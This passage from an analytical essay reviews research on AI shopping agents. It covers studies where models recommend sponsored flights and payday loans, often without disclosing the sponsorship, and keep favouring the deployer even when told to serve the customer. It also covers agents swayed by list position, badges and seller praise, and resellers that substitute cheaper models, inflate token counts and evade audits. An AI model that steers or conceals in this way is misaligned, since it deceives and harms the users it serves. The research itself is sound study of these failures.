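In another test, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, but many models also brought up the sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 90% of trials when it reasoned first. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times, but models that mentioned the sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, which had one of the lowest rates in the first test, failed to disclose it in at least 95% of such cases. A model that usually picks the better deal for the user may therefore still fail to disclose sponsorship.

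*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o. It also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short instruction to their request.

| Instruction added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
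|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Drop the booking-site role and act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The figures without an added instruction are rough. Another language model classified each reply, and the 46.9% rose to 65% and 71% when Maier and colleagues tried two other classifiers on the same replies. With the table, the rate stayed below 2% for all three classifiers.

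The paper's title overstates the table's effect, however, because the instruction that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule works for choosing between two similar flights but not between two translators, because the lowest quote may well come from the one using the cheap process. A table also can't include a provider that the deployer has already removed from the search results.

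Newer models have replaced most of the models in these studies, including gpt-3.5-turbo, gpt-4o, and the Grok, GPT, Gemini and Claude models that Wu and colleagues tested. We can therefore learn little from the exact rates about the assistants people use today. But there is no sign in the replication that newer models steer less. Its two highest rates came from Qwen3.5-9B (81%) and Qwen3.6-35B (73%), which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February and April 2026.

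### Why wealth mattered more than the commission

Maier and colleagues also varied the airline's commission and the traveller's wealth, using gpt-3.5-turbo, the oldest of their twelve models. They ran 100 trials for each combination. The table gives the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | Traveller has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
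| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

Much of the wealth effect depends on whether the traveller can afford the flight. The sponsored flights in the replication cost $1,200 to $1,500, more than a traveller with $500 can pay. Going from $500 to $5,000 accounts for about three-quarters of the total effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that models avoid recommending flights the user can't afford because those recommendations are unlikely to lead to a sale. If so, avoiding them serves the deployer as much as the traveller.

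The rest of the effect fits the formula that Wu and colleagues use to describe a model's choice:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. The baseline *α* measures how readily the model recommends sponsors in general, and *β* and *γ* measure the weight it gives to the user's and the company's interests. Dividing the price difference by wealth makes the same extra cost count for less when the user is richer. The typical difference of $750 is 15% of $5,000 but less than 0.4% of $200,000.

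The commission probably mattered little because it didn't change the model's task. The prompt already encouraged the model to favour sponsors, and a higher commission only meant more money for the company. Belotti and colleagues promised a bonus, which didn't improve accuracy, perhaps for a similar reason. Another explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that some models recommend sponsors so often that the rate has little room to rise. That can't explain the $500 column, where models recommended sponsors at most 15% of the time and still didn't do so more often when the commission rose.

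This indifference doesn't protect users, because a deployer can tell its AI agent to prefer the services that pay the highest commission, or sort the search results by commission before the model sees them.

Maier and colleagues also claim to have closely matched the earlier study's baseline for gpt-3.5-turbo, with an *α* of 0.81 against 0.86, but the comparison is doubtful. Their 0.81 is in log-odds, which is a probability of about 69%, while the earlier study's published baselines all lie between 0 and 1 and look like probabilities. If they are, the gap is about 17 percentage points.

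### Ordered and inferred steering

The travel blog View from the Wing, in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, objects that the experiment shows only that language models follow instructions, which is good for safety. It adds that the lowest price isn't always best for the user, since a wealthier traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline.

Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so any preference for particular airlines should roughly cancel out. A stronger objection is that the deployer's prompt asked for steering. The experiments don't show that any company gives its assistant such a prompt.

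But the models also made decisions that the prompt left open. They recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor, although the basic instruction was only to favour certain airlines. The models inferred users' wealth from details such as their occupation.

An AI agent that infers that the company wants it to favor a sponsored option can also keep doing so after being told to put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues told some models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended it in more than 90% of trials. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it much less often even when told to serve only the company. In the replication, gpt-4o's rate fell from 45% to 26% when the system prompt put the customer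 first. It rose only to 47% when the prompt put the company first, so for that model the original suggestion had nearly the same effect as an order to favor the company.

The most worrying case involves payday loans, which are small, very expensive loans. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders to a user in financial trouble only when "necessary for the user's benefit". Every model they tested except Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the loans at least 60% of the time. Maier and colleagues counted promotion in 958 of 1,000 replies from the open-weight models and all 200 from the OpenAI ones. They searched for words such as "payday loan", so they would also count a warning against the loans as promotion. They put the overcount below 2% after reading 30 replies, which are too few to establish that.

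Ordered and inferred steering need different remedies. A deployer can stop ordered steering by deleting a sentence from the prompt or changing the search tool, and a regulator can ask to see the prompt and the tool. Inferred steering requires testing the model's behaviour and perhaps retraining it. In both studies, the models were told who the sponsors were, so the results can't show whether a model would favour its deployer's partners without any prompt.

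### Does steering change what people buy?

Mira's AI agent may place the order itself, but many systems still ask for approval, so the persuasiveness of a recommendation also matters. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way for travel companies to audit this. In a simulated market, one language model writes a sales message for a holiday package, with instructions to maximise the company's commission. Another model plays the traveller and reads either that message or a plain template that states the price, the commission rate and any extras. It then rates the package's fit and perceived risk, trust in the message and the urgency of the decision. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the package's price and value to produce a decision to accept or reject.

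When Qwen-14B played the traveller, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, or 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs (p = 0.003). With Llama-3.1-8B, the 3.50-point increase was not statistically significant. A later run with 270 pairs found a significant increase of 2.96 points.

The audit measures persuasion, not the choice of provider, because the package was the same in both versions. It therefore doesn't show how often a travel company would sell somebody the wrong holiday. Liu also included only cases close to the threshold for acceptance, where a message is most likely to make a difference. The comparison was with a bare template, not a message written to serve the traveller, so some of the effect may come from fluent writing rather than the commission. The models were small and already dated. The method would be more useful if it compared two equally polished messages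 and let the company's agent choose the package.

Better evidence comes from two experiments with human buyers, which Liu describes. Salvi and colleagues secretly labelled a random fifth of the e-books as sponsored and had 2,012 participants shop for one. People who shopped through a language model chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for those using ordinary search, and most didn't notice the steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) adds that when participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, those the AI had persuaded showed no significant sign of having done worse.

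This makes sense, because a randomly chosen book is on average as good as any other. Steering buyers between similar products may do them little harm. But real sponsors aren't chosen at random, and in a market like Mira's the provider with the most to spend on commissions may do the worst work.

### A duty of loyalty or a disclosed commission?

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) argue that AI shopping agents should meet the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on human agents. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit and not to profit from the position.

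Developers usually train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai think that these aims, as developers usually understand them, don't cover loyalty. The $450 purchase, for example, is within budget, harms nobody in the usual sense and doesn't require a false statement. Riedl and Desai want developers to train for loyalty to the user as well.

The main objection is that commissions can pay for a service that users want but wouldn't buy. If an AI agent saves Mira two hours and costs her nothing, she may be happy for it to take $20 from the translator. This kind of funding can bring in a lot of money. Maier and colleagues cite reports that advertising in ChatGPT reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks of its pilot in January 2026. Wu and colleagues respond that assistants funded by advertising probably serve their users much less well than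 those without it. That is a real drawback, but a flawed free service can still be better for them than no service.

The two positions can be partly reconciled, because agency law lets a principal consent to such payments if the agent discloses the important facts and deals fairly. But it is hard to give the user enough information to consent. Riedl and Desai's buyer wouldn't learn from "This seller pays us a commission" that the same item was available for $425. A more useful notice would also show the best offer from a seller that pays no commission. That would help Mira only a little, since she can compare two translators' prices but not their work.

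For services whose quality is hard to judge, it would be better to remove the deployer's reason to steer orders. If every translator paid the deployer the same $20 per order, the deployer would earn nothing extra by favouring one over another. A uniform 10% commission would be slightly worse, because the deployer would earn $10 more from a $400 quote than from a $300 one. A flat fee would still give the deployer a reason to leave out translators who refuse to pay, and to place an order when Mira would be better off without one. But a translator could no longer win her order by spending less on the work and using the savings to pay a higher commission.

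## How well can the AI agent judge providers before it buys?

Even if no translator pays the deployer a commission, the AI agent has to tell an expert from a provider that uses the cheap process, when both will call themselves experts.

### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when sellers know the quality of what they offer and buyers don't. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and half are bad ("lemons"). A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 and $3,000 respectively. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and buyers who realise this won't pay more than $4,000. No good cars are sold, even though each sale would have created $2,000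 of value.

Mira's market doesn't unravel in quite this way. Even the cheap process gives her $400 of value on average, so she would pay more than the expert's cost of $250 even if she expected to get the cheap process. But cheap providers can still undercut the experts. An AI agent that knew what the expert process costs could reject a $200 quote as too low for expert work, but the cheap provider could then quote $260 and earn even more, so the agent needs some evidence of quality besides the price.

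If half the available translators are experts, picking one at random creates $500 of value on average, compared with $650 for always finding an expert. Evidence that always identified an expert would therefore be worth $150 per order, and each percentage point added to the chance of finding one is worth $3.

### More options, worse choices

An AI agent's clearest advantage over a person is that it can search cheaply. Mira might email three translators, while her agent could question a hundred. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested how much this helps in a simulated market where customers' AI agents deal with the AI agents of restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items or services, plus one or two features such as live music or multilingual staff. The customer's benefit from an order is:

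benefit = *V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the value of a suitable order, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the requested items.

When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than always buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. That rule doesn't account for features such as parking, which the agents could ask about.

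But longer lists made the choices worse. Going from three search results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, and those that contacted more didn't do better. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. According to Bansal and colleagues, a fast response gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. They suspect that this preference explains some of the harm from long lists, because the first proposal is more likely to come from an unsuitable business when the list is long.

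Favouring the first offer could be especially bad for Mira. A provider that plans to run the manual through translation software can quote a price immediately, while an expert may want to read some of the manual first. Her deployer could reduce the problem by collecting quotes until a deadline and showing them to the model in random order.

The simulation includes services, but none of its contractors does bad work. A contractor is suitable if its services and features match the request. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent can find a match, which is easier than recognising good workmanship.

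### Position, ratings and badges

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop called ACES to test what influences an AI agent's choice (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). The shop shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, and the agent picks one for a typical buyer. Allouah and colleagues made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The random changes separate the effect of a high rating, for example, from the effect of the quality that earned it.

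They then fitted a standard model of choice, which gives each product a score *U*:

*U* = position + labels + *a* × ln(price) + *b* × rating + *c* × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

The chance that the agent picks a product is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. The table applies the fitted scores to a product that starts with a 10% chance.

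| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved from the bottom row to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge added | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating raised by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label added | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Moving a product to the top row more than doubled its chances of being chosen by two of the three models, even though position carried no information about quality. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a web page, which matters because AI agents that buy software services are likely to see such lists.

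The badge also had a large effect. With Gemini, a seller that received it could raise its price by 138% without losing sales. The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen. Models in the sponsored-flight experiments often recommended sponsors, probably because the deployer's prompt encouraged them to, whereas the label in ACES was only information on the page.

People have similar biases, but theirs may be weaker. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between the same pairs of similar products. The probability that a person chose a product changed by 4 percentage points with the order of the products, 5 with ratings, 9.4 with price and 9.9 with persuasive phrases such as "best seller". The largest effects in the AI agents exceeded 90 points. Cherep and colleagues treat all of these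 responses as signs of bias, which seems right for order but not for price or ratings. If two products are nearly the same, always choosing the cheaper one is sensible.

Both studies used consumer goods. Everyone who buys a particular model of stapler gets the same product, so its rating can be very informative for the next buyer. A translator's rating is less informative, because the next job may go to a different employee or get less care. Past customers who couldn't read the translation may also have based their ratings mostly on whether it arrived on time. Ratings can also serve as a bond, but as information they deserve less weight for translators than for staplers. The position bias probably carries over to services, since it doesn't depend on what the listings describe.

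### When the seller writes the evidence

An AI agent's main evidence about a provider is often the provider's own description. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer's agent without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

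In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran a similar test on automated services, such as weather forecasts and email senders. AI agents find these services in registries, directories where each provider writes its own listing. In each trial of the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano or GPT-5.4 mini read two listings and had to call one of the services.

Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's listing, including calling it "world-class" and claiming that software architects vouch for it, raised its share of choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, did no better than a single superlative. When the listings were identical, the models chose the first one about 86% of the time.

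Of the results on models from 2026, these come closest to repeating the earlier experiments. They suggest that position bias persists, although its direction varies. In a looser, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. Nano and mini are small models, however, and larger ones may be harder to sway.

Praise misled the models most when they had to compare numbers. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that didn't cover the required region or language. But when a tool's capacity was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when the units differed. For a 300 MB file, it chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit 80% of the time. If praise lowered Mira's chance of finding an expert by the 35 points seen with nano, it would cost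 $105 per order.

Wang then tested showing each tool's limits in separate fields instead of in a paragraph, a remedy that a registry could apply. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the limits were numerical.

| Format of the listing | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 84% | 49% |
| Separate fields | 88% | 75% |

The fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise, and also removing the praise raised nano to 88%. With mini, the fields alone didn't help, but removing the praise did. Warning the agent that some tools came from commercial partners helped only one of the five models in the exploratory experiment. Fixing the problem in a registry may therefore work better than fixing it in each buyer's prompt.

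Providers are unlikely to give up praise on their own. Suppose two equally good tools each get half the orders, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by *κ*. If only one provider uses praise, its share becomes:

*κ* ÷ (*κ* + 1)

Wang estimates that *κ* is about 23 for nano, so a provider that uses praise when its rival doesn't gets 96% of orders, and the rival gets 4%. If both use praise or neither does, each gets 50%. Praise therefore gains a provider 46% of all orders whatever its rival does, so both will pay for it even though the effects cancel out. Wang likens a registry full of unverifiable descriptions to Akerlof's market, and the comparison fits because praise costs a bad provider no more than a good one.

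Wang's findings are provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims. The remedy may also work less well for human services, because fields can keep flattering prose from distracting the agent but can't by themselves stop a provider from lying. A registry can test whether a tool accepts a 300 MB file, but a field marked "revised by a professional translator" is only as reliable as whoever filled it in.

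Some sellers go further and hide instructions to AI agents in their pages.

### How a platform and sellers exploit the same bias

A marketplace that ranks providers has its own reason to take advantage of position bias. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulates a market with a platform, six sellers of varying quality and one AI agent that buys for consumers. Each round has five steps:

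1. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on the sellers' bids. It can also award a badge or add a decoy, a poor offer that makes another look better.
2. Each seller decides how much to bid for a high position and how heavily to tailor its description to AI agents.
3. The AI agent scores the products and picks one, usually favouring those with higher scores.
4. The winning seller earns its profit margin minus the cost of its bid, and the platform takes a cut of the bid payment.
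5. The platform and sellers learn which choices paid off and tend to repeat them.

The agent scores each seller as 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price, plus bonuses for position, badges and persuasive text. First place adds 1.30 to the score, a figure Affonso chose to reflect results such as those from ACES. The best seller has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, so a consumer who buys from it gains 0.41. The worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32, which leaves the consumer 0.12 worse off. But before bonuses, their scores differ by only 0.054. If the worst seller is in first place and the best is in fourth, the agent is about 3.5 times as likely to choose the worst as the best.

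The platform and sellers don't need to communicate to take advantage of this. A seller finds that bidding brings it more orders, and the platform finds that ranking by bids brings it more revenue. Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds each, with these average results:

| Who adapts | Consumer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
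| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When only the sellers adapt, consumers benefit, because better sellers have more to spend on their descriptions and the platform still ranks by quality. When the platform adapts too, low-quality sellers can buy high positions. Affonso calls this collusion, although the sellers' combined profit falls by 21.5% because they have to bid against each other. The platform's revenue rises from zero to 0.027. Each seller would still do worse if it stopped bidding, and the lowest-quality seller wins more orders than it would under a ranking by quality.

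Affonso also claims that the joint harm is more than double what the separate effects would predict, since −27.0% and +9.6% add up to only −17.4%. This is doubtful because in the platform-only case the sellers never bid, so the platform earns nothing whatever it does and has no payoffs to learn from. The 27.0% loss therefore can't measure the effect of profit-seeking. The overall 37.1% loss doesn't depend on that comparison.

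Fixing position bias is also a less promising remedy than it looks. Affonso concludes that it would remove nearly 80% of the harm, but if every bonus is set to zero, the agent chooses almost at random because quality and price barely affect its score. The consumer's average gain would then be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 under joint exploitation. When the platform ranks by quality, position bias makes up for the agent's poor judgement, so an agent without the bias would also need to become better at recognising quality.

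No language model took part in the simulation, so it shows how such exploitation could arise, not how common it is.

### Why shared errors do more damage

People make mistakes when they shop too, but different people make different ones. If some buyers favour the top result, others the nicest logo and others a familiar name, their errors partly cancel out, because a good provider loses some orders to these errors and gains others from them. If all the buyers use the same AI model, its errors favour the same provider each time and don't cancel out.

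Shared errors also make manipulation more profitable. Suppose a provider spends $500 finding a phrase that appeals to a certain kind of buyer, and each extra order earns it $150. If the phrase sways 2 of 100 buyers, the provider earns $300 and loses $200 overall. If all 100 buyers use the same model and the phrase wins 20 of their orders, the provider earns $3,000 and makes a profit of $2,500. The provider can also test the phrase on the model as often as it likes before using it.

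Affonso's robustness test doesn't quite capture this difference, because all its buyers are biased in the same direction, whereas human errors often aren't. The test mixes strongly and weakly biased buyers, and the loss to consumers falls from 36.2% when all are strongly biased to 21.9% when all are weakly biased.

Competition between models provides some protection, because their biases differ. In ACES, GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Claude the two middle ones, so no single position was best for selling to both. But a model update can suddenly change demand across a whole market. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Errors shared by all of a model's users are at least easier to fix, because a developer that finds one can correct it for everyone at once.

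### What the agent gives away about its user

An AI agent may reveal as much to providers as it learns from them. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones by talking to a seller's agent. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay, which the researchers had set at one of six levels from $50 to $500. They ran 720 conversations, describing the buyer to the shopping agent in two ways.

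Some agents received only a description of the buyer, such as a consultant who travels often and wants a reliable premium product. For every extra $100 the buyer would pay, the estimate rose by $100 on average. The other agents received an exact budget and were told to keep it secret, and the estimate rose by only $21 per $100. Telling agents to hide the budget therefore worked fairly well, but the agents with only a description revealed information about what the buyer would pay by asking the questions such a buyer would ask. Even when Alavi and Nozari removed the buyer's occupation, lifestyle and similar details from the transcripts, the estimate rose by $93 per $100.

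The near-perfect match is partly due to the experiment's design. Alavi and Nozari wrote each profile to suggest a price level, so the estimating model had to recover a stereotype rather than a real person's valuation. It would presumably have misjudged the valuation of a thrifty consultant. The experiment covers only headphones, but the mechanism should apply at least as strongly to services, since a provider often needs to know what the work is for.

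Mira's AI agent can choose and brief a translator well only if it knows that the manual contains safety warnings for professional electricians, but a translator who hears this can guess that she will pay a lot. If the translator then charges her $800 instead of $400, the extra $400 is rent, and no value is lost. But if the translator overestimates her limit and asks for $950, more than the $900 that expert work is worth to her, she may not buy, and the whole $650 of value would be lost.

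Competing quotes would limit the damage, provided the agent compares them rather than accepting the first. Alavi and Nozari suggest placing an anonymous intermediary between buyer and seller, rotating the buyer's profile or pooling several buyers' requests. All three would make the service less personal. As a simpler precaution, Mira could have her agent request quotes by giving only the word count, languages and deadline, then send the other details only to the translators it shortlists.

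## Can anyone tell whether the provider did the work that was paid for?

An AI agent that has picked a good translator still has to find out whether the translator did the job properly. How hard that is depends on when, if ever, a buyer can judge the work. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying from those that become clear only in use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which a buyer may never be able to judge. One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they can't tell whether the operation was necessary.

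Most services that AI agents buy mix all of these qualities:

| Service | What shows at once | What shows later | What may never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, such as a list of business addresses | Number of entries | Addresses that don't exist | Businesses missing from the list |
| Translation | Length and layout | Errors that readers report | Errors that readers put up with |
| Legal review of a contract | Comments in the margin | A bad clause that causes a dispute | A bad clause that nobody invokes |
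| AI inference (running a model to answer a request) | The answer | Mistakes in the answer | Which model produced it |

Whether a buyer can check the work also depends on what they know. A French-speaking electrician could judge Mira's manual in an afternoon, but Mira may have to trust the translator. Her AI agent reads French, so it could check the translation for her if it is a good enough judge.

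A seller of a credence good can skimp on the work or bill for more than it did. Sellers of AI inference, the best-studied case, can do both.

### Selling one model and running another

Sellers usually charge for AI inference by the token, which is a word or part of a word. According to *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a million output tokens cost $20 from Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but only $0.15 from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. A reseller that charges $20 for Opus and buys it at the official price earns nothing. If it secretly uses gpt-oss-120b, it keeps $19.85 per million tokens. This practice, called model substitution, is profitable because switching to a cheaper model lowers the seller's cost without lowering the price per token.

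One bad answer doesn't show that a provider secretly used a cheaper model than the buyer paid for, because good models fail too. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) cites test results in which Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, although Opus cost 3.4 times as much. Even a buyer who could grade every result perfectly would need about 120 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that Sonnet had been substituted for Opus, with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider.

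In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they sell. These are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model being sold. For example, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

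That figure probably overstates the cheating. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, which wouldn't save the seller money. The tool also wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions when Zhang and colleagues tested it on services they had set up themselves.

The largest loss of quality was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Substitution doesn't clearly explain the drop, because the fingerprint matched the right model at all three. A buyer can apparently get the right model and still get much worse service. The resellers may have changed the model's settings, but the data can't establish the cause.

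A buyer can also miss a swap by testing only one subject. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 42.9% on a test of advanced science, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

These services don't represent the whole market well, since 15 of the 17 had operators who didn't properly identify themselves. But an AI agent that shops by price could easily choose one of them.

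### Inflated token counts

A seller can also run the right model but lie about how many tokens it produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". If the seller reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", the buyer pays twice as much for the same word.

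Competition can make overreporting of tokens worse. A dishonest seller could advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens and collect the same amount for each answer. An AI agent that compared advertised prices would prefer that seller to an honest rival.

One possible safeguard is to make sellers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that odd splits stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a seller can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers' algorithm splits some of the tokens, checks whether the result is plausible and, if it isn't, reports the true count. With a small Llama model, it overcharged by up to 11.2% under settings that allowed very unlikely tokens. Under stricter settings,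 the overcharge fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

A better remedy is to charge by the character, since the buyer can count characters. If tokens average four characters, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and the seller earns the same on average. This removes the reason to misreport how the text splits into tokens. It doesn't stop the seller from substituting a cheaper model, which can write just as many characters. It also doesn't help with hidden reasoning that the seller bills for, since the buyer has no text to count.

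Auditors might catch misreporting by sellers that still charge by the token. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) designed an audit in which a trusted third party keeps querying a seller until the evidence is strong enough. They prove that the audit always detects misreporting eventually and rarely accuses an honest seller.

*Token Inflation* (2026) is more pessimistic, because it demonstrates ways around three recent auditing frameworks. One of them, PALACE, predicts how many hidden reasoning tokens an answer needed. A dishonest seller can raise the prediction by rewriting the answer or by corrupting training data it supplies to the auditor. More disclosure doesn't solve the problem if the seller controls what it discloses.

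### Comparing the seller's answers with the real model's

An auditor with access to a trusted copy of a model can compare its answers with the seller's. Individual answers vary, so the comparison has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both sources, then calculate a distance *D*:

*D* = *S*(seller, seller) + *S*(trusted, trusted) − 2 × *S*(seller, trusted)

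Here *S* is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, measured by how many positions contain the same token or character. If the seller and the trusted source run the same model, the seller's answers resemble the trusted ones as much as answers from a single source resemble each other, so *D* is close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from those of the published model, but not that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

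In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared this test with other methods and considered how a dishonest seller might respond.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | How a seller could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on writing style | Sample texts from each model | Different models, but not compressed copies | Run a compressed copy |
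| Asking the model what it is | Ordinary access | The model's family, but not reliably its size | Instruct the model to give another name |
| Model Equality Testing | Many answers from a trusted copy | Some compressed copies | Substitute only some of the answers |
| Benchmark scores | Known scores and settings | Much weaker models | Send recognisable test questions to the real model |
| Token probabilities | A trusted copy and a seller that discloses them | Small changes, though hardware differences add noise | Stop disclosing them |
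| Hardware attestation | Special chips and the seller's cooperation | Which software and model the chip ran | Attack the chip, or handle some requests elsewhere |

Compressed copies were especially hard to detect. The style classifiers did no better than guessing, and Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test in its original form and 77.8% when compressed. If compression reduces quality so little, a buyer may not lose much, although the seller still keeps the saving. Partial substitution is more troubling because when a compressed copy supplied only 20% of the answers, Model Equality Testing flagged the seller no more often than it would flag an honest one.

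The newest audit uses much shorter answers. Miao and colleagues use five prompts that ask a model to choose from a list, such as a set of numbers or colours. A model picks some options more often than others, and these frequencies form its fingerprint. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times and compares the answers with 1,000 stored ones from a trusted source. For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

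Those results are for sellers that substitute every answer. In simulations of partial substitution, the method could estimate the share of substituted answers, with a typical error of about six percentage points when the true share was half. But a seller could learn to recognise the five questions and answer them with the real model. An honest seller can also fail the audit. When Miao and colleagues ran the right model but required answers in a particular style or format, the audit almost always rejected DeepSeek's model. After a failed audit, a deployer should therefore ask about the seller's settings before accusing it of fraud.

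All these comparisons also need a trustworthy reference. That is easy to get for an open-weight model, but for a closed model the only reference is usually the developer's service. An auditor can use that service to check resellers, but can check the service itself only against its past answers.

### Proof from the hardware

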